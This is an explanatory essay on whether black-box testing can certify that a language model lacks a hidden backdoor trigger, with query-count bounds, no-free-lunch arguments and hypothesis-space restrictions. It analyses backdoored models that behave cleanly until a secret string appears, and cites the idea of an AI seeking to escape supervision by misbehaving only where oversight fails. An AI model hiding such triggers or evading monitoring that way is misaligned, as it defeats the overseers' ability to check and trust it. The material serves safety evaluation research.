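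Whether the rule that always predicts 0 succeeds depends on the probability distribution over sequences. If the digits come from a fair coin, the rule makes infinitely many mistakes with probability one. If instead the digit at position *n* is a 1 with probability 1/(*n* + 1)², independently of the others, the expected number of 1s is about 0.64, so with probability one the rule makes only finitely many mistakes and succeeds. With probability exactly one half, it makes no mistakes at all. Belot's theorems hold whichever distribution is closer to the truth, so they don't estimate how often a sensible method would fail in practice.

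### Averaging over every hypothesis

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, do use a distribution, since they compare methods by their average performance over all hypotheses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and no days right in one. If the histories are equally likely, every rule is right half the time on average.

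The No Free Lunch theorems extend this to learning from examples. They show that if all the functions to be learned are equally likely, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this to cross-validation, in which a scientist tries several algorithms on data held back from training and chooses the one that does best. Averaged over all these functions, choosing the one that does worst would work just as well on new inputs.

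A tester who made this assumption would treat every assignment of good and bad responses to inputs as equally likely. After a million good responses, she should still expect the model to misbehave on half of the remaining inputs. Nobody believes this about a real chatbot. As critics soon pointed out, the assumption itself rules out learning from experience. Rao and colleagues, quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, described it as a universe "in which learning is impossible".

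Wolpert uses the uniform average as a tool for proving things about other distributions, not as a description of the world. One such result is that an algorithm which beats another on some distributions must do correspondingly worse on the rest. He concludes that anyone who prefers an algorithm must argue for a distribution that favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has only moved the uniform weighting up a level, from hypotheses to distributions over hypotheses, and still has to justify it. They also doubt that any objective distribution over learning problems exists. In a related dispute in the philosophy of induction, White argued in 2015 that sequences friendly to induction far outnumber unfriendly ones, and *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) sets Wolpert's results against that thesis.

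Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right that a uniform average needs as much defence as any other. Certificates don't depend on the choice of average, because their error bound must hold for every model in the hypothesis space, however unlikely. The relevant result for certificates is a weaker one that Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This does not require infinite sequences. They cite a textbook theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David about learners that see no more than half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a situation in which its expected error is above one quarter but another learner makes no errors.

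### Guarantees relative to a class

Learning theorists can prove that some algorithms work even if no algorithm is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the user gives many standard algorithms a class of hypotheses as well as data, and the guarantee is relative to that class.

Their main example is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the hypothesis in the class that makes the fewest errors on the data. If the class F is finite and the *n* examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best one in the class by at most

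√( ln|F| / 2*n* ).

This holds for every distribution. With 2⁴⁰ hypotheses and 100,000 examples, the gap is at most about 1.2 percentage points. An algorithm that chose the hypothesis with the *most* errors would approach the worst in the class just as reliably. So we have good reason to prefer one algorithm to the other, even though neither is best for every hypothesis.

The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because it doesn't ensure that the class contains a good hypothesis. If every hypothesis in the class is bad, the algorithm finds one that is nearly the least bad. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that an algorithm can be justified relative to a class even though no class has an absolute justification.

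A certificate of absence is also relative to a hypothesis space. The no-free-lunch theorems therefore count against any claim that a method works for every hypothesis space, but not against certificates as such.

### Predicting a model is not the same as certifying it

Belot's results also apply to a model's stream of responses if we write 0 for a good response and 1 for a bad one. The extrapolator that always predicts 0 succeeds, by the strict standard, exactly on the streams with finitely many 1s. A tester needs to know whether the stream contains any 1s at all. The extrapolator's success can't settle this, because it succeeds both when the model never misbehaves and when it misbehaves on a single prompt.

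Certifying that a model lacks a hidden property can be harder than extrapolating its behaviour. If the hypothesis space contains every stream with finitely many failures, one simple rule extrapolates all of them. But no finite test can certify a model that never fails, because other streams in the space match its results throughout the test and fail later.

Testing can also be much easier than extrapolation. Suppose that every bad model in the hypothesis space fails at least once in the first hundred inputs and may do anything after that. The space is uncountable, so every extrapolator fails on uncountably many of its streams. But a tester can still find out whether a model is bad by checking those hundred inputs, even though she can't predict what a bad model will do later.

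| Hypothesis space | Does one extrapolator succeed on every stream? | Can a finite test certify the clean model? |
|---|---|---|
| The clean model and one that fails on every input | yes | yes, with one query |
| All streams with finitely many failures | yes | no |
| The clean model and all models that fail at least once in the first hundred inputs | no | yes, with a hundred queries |
| All streams | no | no |

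Extrapolation and certification can be possible or impossible in all four combinations, so the impossibility of extrapolation does not imply that certification is impossible. For the space of all streams, certification is impossible because of lookalikes, and the proof does not use the absence of a best extrapolator.

Real models also have finitely many inputs. Any extrapolator makes only finitely many mistakes on a finite list, so it trivially meets Belot's strict standard. This is another reason not to apply the theorems directly to tests.

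### No incomplete test suite is best

A closer parallel to Belot's improvement result concerns the tests themselves and needs no infinite sequences. A suite of queries catches a model if the model misbehaves on at least one of them. If a suite leaves out some input *x*, adding *x* gives a larger suite that catches every model the original caught, plus the model that misbehaves only on *x*. So if the hypothesis space contains all models of that sort, no suite is best unless it covers every input. The same holds for adaptive tests, which can be improved by adding a new query after the ones the test makes when every response is good.

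The evil twins also have a counterpart in testing. In the 40-digit example, two suites of a million strings each, with no string in common, catch entirely different models. Each catches exactly a million, so counting the models caught gives no reason to prefer either suite. A tester who thinks an attacker would choose a word still has good reason to try words before random strings, since forty bits can encode five letters, but her belief about the attacker did not come from the model's responses.

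A suite can be adequate without being best in every hypothesis space. If the tester knows that the trigger, if there is one, is among ten particular strings, then ten queries catch every bad model and an eleventh adds nothing. The argument for extending the suite fails here because her hypothesis space contains no model that misbehaves only on an eleventh string. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same point about learning, noting that it is not hard to construct problems that have a best algorithm. Whether a best method exists depends on which hypotheses are possible, so the general claim that there is none cannot settle whether a certificate exists in a particular case.

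### The choice that the data do not make

Suppose Alice thinks only those ten strings could be triggers, while Bob thinks any of the 2⁴⁰ strings could be. They run the same ten queries and see ten good responses. Under her assumption, Alice can certify that the model has no trigger, but Bob can't under his. More good responses won't settle their disagreement until they have tried every string, because until then Bob can't rule out a trigger among the untested ones.

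A bad response to an eleventh string would prove Alice wrong, so test results can show that a hypothesis space is too small, but not that it is large enough. Every certificate from an incomplete test therefore relies on a hypothesis space that somebody chose on other grounds. The size of the test suite and the skill of its designers matter only if there is some reason to think that a bad model would have failed such a suite.

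One could object that this is true of all learning from experience, so it isn't a special problem for AI. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would largely agree. They point out that asking what justifies the hypothesis class, and then what justifies that, soon leads beyond machine learning to the general problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. In their view, the no-free-lunch theorems don't make Hume's problem any worse. Anyone who rejected certificates merely because they rest on an assumption would have to reject most of science too.

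But the assumptions behind different inferences are not equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical mistake. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. A tester therefore has to defend a specific claim about the models she might be testing, not the general claim that the world is regular. For example, she might defend the claim that any of those models that misbehaves at all would have done so on at least one of the inputs she tried.

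## How many queries would exclude a rare trigger?

If a tester knows how often a bad model would fail on her test inputs, she can work out how many inputs to try. A few thousand queries are enough to detect a failure that occurs once in a thousand inputs. To rule out a trigger that could be any one of a trillion strings, she needs to try almost all of them.

### Random sampling

Suppose every bad model in the hypothesis space misbehaves on at least a fraction ε of the test inputs, and the tester draws her inputs independently. As before, *n* queries then all miss the trigger with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring this down to η, she needs about

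n = ln(1/η) / ε

queries. For η = 5% the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the number is 3/ε.

| Share of inputs on which a bad model fails | Queries for η = 5% | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | under a second |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 seconds |
| one in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes |
| one in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days |
| one in 2⁴⁰ | 3.3 trillion | 104 years |

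Raising the confidence level takes comparatively few extra queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that going from 95% to 99% confidence at a failure rate of 0.1% takes about 4,600 queries instead of 3,000.

The same formula gives a bound on the failure rate after a clean test. If *n* independent queries produce no failures, the upper limit at confidence 1 − η is

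U = 1 − η^(1/n),

because a model with a failure rate above U would have passed with probability below η. At 95% confidence U is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. A model that passes 520 prompts could still fail on up to 0.57% of prompts like them.

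*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the bound to audit a detector of AI-written text and lists the conditions under which the bound holds. The tester must fix *n* in advance or use a method designed for early stopping, and the trials must be independent. If many of the 520 prompts are variations on one template, a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest, so the effective number of trials is smaller. Like a certificate, U does not give the probability that the rate is low.

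Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in the 2026 workshop paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply this kind of test to abilities such as skill at cyberattacks. They ask when *k* successes in *n* trials justify the conclusion that a model's true success rate is below some threshold. Using their tests, they found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the evaluations' policy claims.

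They also offer a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every trial and stops once it is decisive. When the capability is truly absent, this test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. However, it can't use many fewer than 3/ε trials for a model that never succeeds, since only further trials make (1 − ε)ⁿ smaller. The 40% reduction must therefore be relative to fixed-size tests that allow a few successes. Checking many capabilities requires more trials for each one. With the standard Bonferroni correction, a tester who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of 20 capabilities allows each an error of 0.25%, which doubles the trials needed per capability.

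The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a model has some harm rate with the hypothesis that the rate is half as high. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

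Kaur also points out that the harm rate depends on how testers try to provoke harm, as well as on the model. Suppose a red-teaming campaign, in which people actively try to make the model misbehave, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds of safety by nine. Getting the same result from random prompts would take about 4,400 of them at the 0.1% rate, so finding better inputs can be more effective than running more of them. But Kaur's 90% is illustrative, and real testers would need some basis for such a figure. They could try the campaign on models with triggers they planted themselves, but this would not show how well it works against kinds of trigger they had not thought of.

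### A trigger that could be anywhere

In the 40-digit example, each bad model misbehaves on one string out of 2⁴⁰, so random sampling takes 104 years at a thousand queries a second. A tester can avoid repeating strings and choose each one in light of earlier responses, but a counting argument shows that she can gain little by doing so.

Suppose the hypothesis space contains a good model m₀ and N bad ones. Each bad model differs from m₀ only on its own set of inputs, and no two of these sets overlap. A test makes at most *n* queries, approves m₀ with probability at least 1 − β, and approves each bad model with probability at most η.

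Run the test on m₀, and let hᵢ be the probability that it queries at least one input in the set of the bad model mᵢ. If it queries none, mᵢ would have given the same responses, so the test would have made the same queries and reached the same verdict. It therefore approves mᵢ with probability at least 1 − β − hᵢ. This must be no more than η, so

hᵢ ≥ 1 − β − η.

Each query falls into at most one of the sets, so *n* queries reach at most *n* of them. The probabilities hᵢ therefore add up to at most *n*. Since there are N of them,

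n ≥ N(1 − β − η).

For the 40-digit example with β = η = 5%, this is 0.9 × 2⁴⁰, or about 9.9 × 10¹¹ queries, which would take 31 years at a thousand a second. The obvious method is to try a random 95% of the strings and approve the model if it passes them all. That would take 33 years at the same rate, so no method could improve on it by much.

Accepting more errors does not help much. If the tester tolerates approving a bad model half the time, the bound is still almost 16 years. Stopping early does not help either, because the bound also holds when *n* is the average number of queries the test makes on m₀. Faster hardware helps with a 40-bit trigger, but each additional bit doubles the number of queries. For a trigger of 62 bits, the length of "Quartz ledger:" in the backdoor experiments described earlier, the bound at a million queries a second is about 130,000 years.

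These figures assume that only the exact string works. If a trigger also worked with any one or two of its 40 digits wrong, 821 strings would work. Random sampling would then need about 4 billion queries, or 46 days at a thousand a second. The tester can assume this tolerance only if she has reason to rule out triggers that need the exact string.

### Why adaptive choice does not help

The bound also applies to adaptive tests. People who try to break chatbots depend on adapting. When a model hesitates or half-complies, they push in that direction. But in the 40-digit example, a bad model responds exactly as m₀ would until the tester hits the trigger, so she makes the same queries she would have made with m₀. If she doesn't randomise, she could write them all down before starting. The first informative response she gets is the misbehaviour itself, and by then she has already found the trigger.

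Adaptation is useful when replies to queries without the trigger contain clues about it. Suppose a bad model's replies got slightly longer with each leading digit that matched its trigger. Two queries, one starting with 0 and the other with 1, would then show that it had a trigger, because the one that matched the first digit would get a longer reply. The tester could find the whole trigger in at most 41 queries by working out one digit at a time.

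Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, measure exactly how much such clues help. Their tester knows that an image classifier has a backdoor and wants any trigger that works. She also knows the H classifiers it could be, each of which responds to a different trigger. If she learns only whether an attempt worked, the best strategy takes H − 1 attempts in the worst case. She may need far fewer if she also sees which label the classifier returns when an attempt fails. With 48 possible classifiers, seeing the labels reduces the worst case from 47 attempts to 5 in one family of classifiers that Hwang and Seok constructed and to 15 in another.

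The two families have identical triggers, and each query produces each label equally often across the 48 classifiers. The families differ only in which classifiers return which labels. Hwang and Seok trained real networks that reproduced these numbers. So knowing exactly how often triggers work is not enough to determine how hard they are to find.

Clues also make it possible to estimate very small probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that comes in degrees, such as extremely long responses. Its method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and searches among similar prompts for worse ones. If one prompt in ten passes the first threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, the probability of passing the sixth is one in a million, though no single step requires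 a rare event. The method estimated the probability of severe behaviour in as few as 200 evaluations. These probabilities are relative to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. An all-or-nothing trigger has no intermediate thresholds, so the search would have nothing to guide it.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives another way to estimate the probability of rare harmful responses to a given prompt. The method creates unsafe versions of the model, samples from them, and reweights the results to match the original model. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such response. But creating the unsafe versions requires altering the model's internal activations,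 so the method is not purely behavioural.

Estimating probabilities too small for random sampling remains a research problem. *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says the problem matters because an AI system with the goal of escaping human supervision might misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision was going to fail.

### Simple models can hide failures too

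The bound applies even if we allow only simple models, because a program can check for a trigger that is one exact string in a single line of code. Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for small Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that turn a string of *k* binary digits into a single digit. An output of 1 stands for a failure, and the tester wants to know how many of the 2ᵏ inputs make the circuit fail.

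Their theorem says that no test with T queries can estimate this number to within M, with probability at least 2/3 for every circuit, if

T(2M + 1) ≤ 2ᵏ/4.

It holds for all sufficiently large *k*, and for circuits whose permitted size is at least a fixed multiple of *k*.

In the proof, a coin toss decides the circuit. On heads it never fails, and on tails it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, treated as binary numbers, at a random position. The second circuit can be small because it only has to compare the input with the first and last numbers in the block. Any tester who doesn't randomise makes a fixed set of T queries to the circuit that never fails, and the random block contains one of these with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2ᵏ, which is at most 1/4. So with probability at least 3/4, she would see only zeros from either circuit. She then has to give the same estimate for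 0 failures and for 2M + 1 failures, and no number is within M of both. She is therefore wrong at least half of the time in those cases, or at least 3/8 of the time overall, which is more than the 1/3 allowed. Yao's principle, a standard result, extends this to testers who randomise.

The number of queries in the theorem can be far larger than the length of the circuit's full description, and the tester still can't tell whether the circuit has failures. Restricting the hypothesis space to simple models is therefore not enough by itself. The kind of simplicity matters, since Wu and colleagues note that random sampling works well for parity functions. They expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks and transformers (the design behind current language models), but they prove theirs only for circuits.

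### Average performance is cheaper to certify

Wu and colleagues also have a positive result, about a model's average loss (a score between 0 and 1 for how badly it responds) instead of single failures. Suppose the model will serve several groups of users, and the tester knows each group's distribution of inputs. She wants to estimate the average loss for every group at once, to within a margin *a*.

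If the groups have no inputs in common, she may have to test each separately, which takes a number of queries proportional to the number of groups divided by *a*². But one query can count towards several groups if they share inputs. To do this, she draws all her inputs from a single distribution Q and, for a group with distribution P, weights each result by P(z)/Q(z), the probability of the input z in that group divided by its probability in her test. On average, the weighted results equal the group's true loss. The estimate is unreliable, however, if some weights are very large, because a few queries then largely determine it.

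The χ² divergence measures this problem. It is the average of (P(z)/Q(z) − 1)² over inputs drawn from Q, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. For any choice of Q, some group has the largest divergence. The χ² radius V is what remains of this largest divergence when the tester chooses Q as well as possible. With *g* groups and an allowed error probability η, the number of queries she needs is at most proportional to

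(1 + V) ln(g/η) / a².

For example, suppose each group draws uniformly from its own half of a common pool of inputs. If Q is uniform on the whole pool, every weight is either 0 or 2, so V is at most 1. By this formula, 1,000 such groups at η = 5% need about seven times as many queries as one group. The guarantee holds whatever function the model computes. Wu and colleagues also show that the number of queries must grow with V, even for adaptive tests, as long as no group puts much more weight than the test does on extremely rare inputs. Some growth with ln *g* is also unavoidable.

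Random sampling can certify averages for any model because a rare failure barely affects an average. For the same reason, an accurate average cannot rule out a rare trigger.

### Rare in testing, common in use

A trigger that is rare in the test may be common after release. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose inputs with the trigger make up at most a fraction ε of the test distribution and at least a fraction δ of the deployment distribution. Let L be the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and those without. A passive tester, who draws *n* independent inputs from the test distribution, wants to estimate the average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that for either the safe model or the unsafe one, her expected error is at least

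(δL/4)(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is again the probability of never meeting the trigger. If she never meets it, the two models look the same to her, although their losses in deployment differ by at least δL. If ε is one in a million, δ is 10% and L is 1, then after 100,000 queries she has only about a 10% chance of having seen the trigger, and her expected error is still at least 2.3 percentage points.

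Wu and colleagues' method does not remove the difficulty, because it assumes the tester knows the deployment distributions. Even with that knowledge, sampling from the original test distribution would take many queries, because the χ² divergence from test to deployment is at least about δ²/ε, which is 10,000 in this example. A tester who could sample from the deployment distribution instead would have a 95% chance of meeting a trigger with δ = 10% within about 30 queries.

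An adaptive tester may choose any input, including snow, so the passive bound doesn't apply to her. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers uses a trigger set chosen at random, by a hash function that puts each input in the set with probability ε. Whatever she queries next, it has probability ε of being in the set, so *n* queries reach the set with probability at most *n*ε. Her expected error in the worst case is at least

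(εL/4)(1 − nε).

This bound is much weaker, only about 0.2 millionths with the same numbers, because it contains ε instead of δ. Srivastava explains that a random set makes up a fraction ε of *any* fixed distribution on average, so it can't be both rare in testing and common in deployment. To get a large δ against an adaptive tester, Srivastava gives the deployment environment secret information and relies on a cryptographic assumption.

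Secrecy alone is enough if the deployment distribution can depend on the trigger. Someone who plants a 40-digit string in a model knows it and can put it in every prompt. The trigger then has δ = 1 for that person's prompts, while the tester still has 2⁴⁰ possible strings to consider and the counting bound is still 31 years. This requires no cryptography, only a hypothesis space that contains all the strings. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst-case models and don't show that models from ordinary training behave like this.

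### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers did the same arithmetic long before language models. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered computers that control aircraft or nuclear reactors, which were typically required to have a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.1 million years. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would wait 114 years on average for a single failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that a test with acceptable error rates needs three failures and takes 342 years. The rule of three gives the same figure for a test that ends with no failures.

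Time is less of an obstacle for language models. Developers can run many copies, and they don't have to wait for inputs to arrive in real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing to meet the aircraft standard. But a popular model receives far more inputs than an aircraft computer. If it answers a billion prompts a day, developers would need three billion test prompts to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once a day, and three years' worth of traffic to show that it fails less than once a year.

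Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

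The other is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could establish each version's failure rate with a few million tests. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

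Such an experiment can show that unreliable programs don't fail independently, but it can't confirm that very reliable ones do. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. After a century of testing, engineers would most likely have seen no joint failure. They might then assume independence and estimate the system's failure rate at about three in ten billion per hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher. Confirming independence by experiment would take at least as much testing as the assumption was supposed to save.

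## Which restrictions on the hypothesis space would allow a certificate?

Ruling out a trillion possible triggers takes about a trillion queries if each query can rule out only one. Other hypothesis spaces of the same size take fewer than ten. The number depends on how many inputs make each bad model behave differently from the clean one.

### The general condition

Suppose that a deterministic model *m* without the hidden property answers a finite set Q of queries. Its answers certify that it lacks the property exactly when no model in the hypothesis space has the property and agrees with *m* on all of Q, because such a model would get the same certificate. The *disagreement set* of two models is the set of inputs on which they respond differently. Q must therefore contain at least one input from the disagreement set of *m* and each model in the space that has the property.

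Software engineers use a similar condition. Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, call a set of tests adequate for a program if the tests distinguish it from every non-equivalent program on a list of alternatives. They took this definition from 1982 work by Budd and Angluin. To build such a set, their software finds an alternative that agrees with the program on all tests so far, looks for an input on which the two differ, and adds that input to the tests. It repeats this until no alternative is left. In one example, the alternatives are 16 short programs for deciding whether an item is on a list.

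An adequate set rules out harmless alternatives as well as harmful ones, which is more than a certificate of absence requires. Bergadano and Gunetti also cite a 1987 comparison that found that many simple classes of programs can be learned in the limit even when no finite adequate set exists.

For random queries, the condition concerns the size of the disagreement sets. Suppose the tester can draw inputs from a distribution under which every bad model disagrees with *m* with probability at least γ. She certifies the model if it responds as *m* would on all of *n* independent draws. As before, a bad model passes with probability at most (1 − γ)ⁿ ≤ e^(−γn), so she needs at most

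n = ln(1/η) / γ

queries. Here γ takes the place of ε, the share of inputs on which a bad model misbehaves. But γ counts every difference from *m*, including harmless ones, so it can be much larger. A model with a rare trigger would be easy to catch if planting the trigger also changed its spelling in every tenth reply.

To use harmless differences, the tester has to know how a clean model would respond. If a clean model could be any of *g* known models, she can certify a model whose responses match one of them. A bad model then has *g* chances to pass by coincidence, so she needs ln(*g*/η)/γ queries. At η = 1%, she needs four times as many queries for a million possible clean models as for one.

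The fixed and random versions imply each other when there are finitely many bad models. If some set of *k* queries certifies *m*, then drawing uniformly from that set gives γ of at least 1/*k*. Conversely, suppose there are N bad models and each disagrees with *m* on a random query with probability at least γ. After *n* random queries, the expected number of bad models that still match *m* is at most N e^(−γn). Once *n* exceeds ln(N)/γ, this number is below 1, so some set of *n* queries excludes them all.

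Both versions fail in the 40-digit example. Each bad model has its own single trigger string, so Q must contain all 2⁴⁰ strings, and no distribution over them can make γ larger than 2⁻⁴⁰.

### Parity functions

A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of the digits in a fixed selection from a string are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are 2⁴⁰ parity functions of 40 digits, one for each selection, so this hypothesis space is almost exactly as large as the one with the triggers.

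Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. This is because at least one digit affects one function's output but not the other's. Flipping that digit changes only one of the two outputs, so it pairs each string on which the functions agree with one on which they disagree. Wu and colleagues use this to show that random sampling can certify a parity function.

With γ = 1/2, a wrong parity function passes *k* random queries with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Seven queries bring this probability below 1%, however many digits there are. To be certain, the tester can use the 40 strings that each contain a single 1, since the responses show which digits the function depends on. She cannot be certain with fewer than 40 queries, because some wrong parity function would match all the responses.

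Under this restriction, a model that selects the wrong digits gives the wrong output on half of all inputs, so a test on a uniformly random input has a one-in-two chance of detecting the error.

### Low-degree polynomials

Polynomials are less rigid than parity functions but have a similar property. Take polynomials in several variables with arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that each variable has only finitely many values. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, counting repeats, so *x*²*y* has degree 3. Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, gives the main result. If a polynomial of degree *d* is not identically zero, and one draws each variable at random from a set of size |S|, the polynomial comes out as zero with probability at most

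d / |S|.

With one variable, this is the fact that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. The difference between two distinct polynomials of degree at most *d* is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most *d*, so the two polynomials agree on a random input with probability at most *d*/|S|.

For example, a polynomial in 20 variables with no variable raised to a power above 5 has a total degree of at most 100. With arithmetic modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1, a wrong polynomial of this kind passes a single random query with probability below one in 21 million. Certainty would require 6²⁰ queries, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, because such a polynomial has that many coefficients. Lipton and Richard DeMillo published a version of this result in 1978 for people who test programs.

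The large prime matters. If every variable is a binary digit and arithmetic is modulo 2, any function from strings to 0 or 1 is a polynomial. A parity function is a sum of digits, so it has degree 1. The function that returns 1 only when all 40 digits are 1s is their product, which has degree 40. (For any other trigger string, replace *x* by 1 + *x* for each digit that should be 0.) A standard result in coding theory is that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* over binary digits disagree on at least 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs, and this bound is the best possible.

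Parity functions and exact triggers are therefore the two ends of one scale:

| Highest degree allowed | Smallest possible disagreement (γ) | Random queries for η = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parity functions) | 1/2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | about 96 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 3,070 |
| 20 | about one in a million | about 3.1 million |
| 40 (exact 40-digit triggers) | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 3.3 trillion |

A tester could certify a model if she knew its behaviour had low degree in this sense, which would rule out any exact check of many digits at once.

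Ordinary neural networks don't have to satisfy this restriction. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, often the ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To check for a 40-digit trigger, a unit can count the digits that match the trigger and subtract 39. The result is 1 if all 40 match and 0 or less otherwise, so after the ReLU the unit outputs 0 for every string except the trigger. A single unit can therefore compute a polynomial of degree 40, and a large network has millions of units.

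### Machines with a bounded number of states

Some systems have memory, so their responses depend on earlier inputs. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states. For each input symbol, it produces an output and either moves to another state or stays in the same one. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push.

Engineers test whether a machine they cannot open behaves like a specification, which is itself a finite-state machine. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains that testers first choose a "fault domain", the set of machines they consider possible, which is their hypothesis space. A test suite is complete if every machine in the fault domain that passes it is equivalent to the specification.

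The usual restriction is to machines with at most *m* states, an idea that goes back to Edward Moore and Frederick Hennie. This limits how many inputs are needed to reveal any difference between the machine and its specification. To see why, we can group the states of both by their responses to all sequences of one input, then two inputs, and so on. Each step can only split groups, and if a step splits none, no later step will either. If the specification has *n* states, the groups can split at most *n* + *m* − 1 times, so any difference shows up within *n* + *m* − 1 inputs.

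Trying every sequence of that length would be slow. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a more economical suite, now called the W-method. As *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) describes it, each test has three parts:

- a sequence that leads to a particular state of the specification;
- any sequence of up to *e* + 1 inputs, where *e* is the number of extra states allowed;
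- a sequence from a set whose responses tell the specification's states apart.

The middle part is there because a machine with only *e* extra states cannot hide any of them more than *e* steps from the states that the tester already knows how to reach. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as at most proportional to

n² · p^(e+1),

where *p* is the number of input symbols. For a specification with 20 states and 10 input symbols, taking the constant of proportionality as 1, this gives:

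| Extra states allowed | Tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 400,000 | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 400 million | 5 days |
| 10 | 40 trillion | about 1,300 years |

The exponential growth comes from machines that work like combination locks, an example Moore already used. A lock that opens after 40 correct binary digits needs about 40 extra states to track its progress. Allowing for these states multiplies the number of tests by 2⁴⁰, the same factor as in the trigger example.

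Any finite test suite also stops being complete once the bound on the number of states is loose enough. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) proves this and shows how to calculate a number of states at which a given suite must be incomplete. In one of its examples, a suite of two tests is complete for machines with two states but not for machines with four.

Vaandrager and Melse made some progress on this problem with a hypothesis space that allows many more extra states, provided that none of them is far away. Every state must be at most *k* inputs from the end of some sequence on a known list, and the number of states can grow exponentially with *k*. Two established methods of building test suites already cover all such machines. However, the last states of a 40-digit lock are about 40 inputs deep, so *k* would have to be about 40 and the suite would be as large as before.

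Neural networks have a bounded number of states because they run on computers with finite memory, but the bound is far too large to help. A language model's next response can depend on every token it has read, so it may need as many states as there are possible inputs. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a small bound is realistic even for conventional software, since adding one yes-or-no variable may double the number of states.

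### Bounded rates of change

If a model's behaviour changes only gradually as the input changes, one good response limits how bad the responses to nearby inputs can be. Suppose an input consists of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and a judge scores each response from 0 (good) to 1 (bad). Suppose also that the score changes by at most L times the largest change in any number. The clean model scores 0 on every input, and a bad model scores 1 on at least one.

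Near that input, the bad model's score can't drop to 0 at once. It stays positive at every point where each number differs by less than 1/L. So the tester can query a grid whose points are slightly less than 2/L apart, because every possible input then has a grid point close enough to expose it. This takes about

(L/2)ᵈ

queries. She can't do much better. Divide the inputs into (L/2)ᵈ cells of width 2/L. For each cell there is a bad model that scores 1 at its centre, falls steadily to 0 at its edges and scores 0 everywhere else. These models have disjoint disagreement sets, so any certificate needs a query inside every cell.

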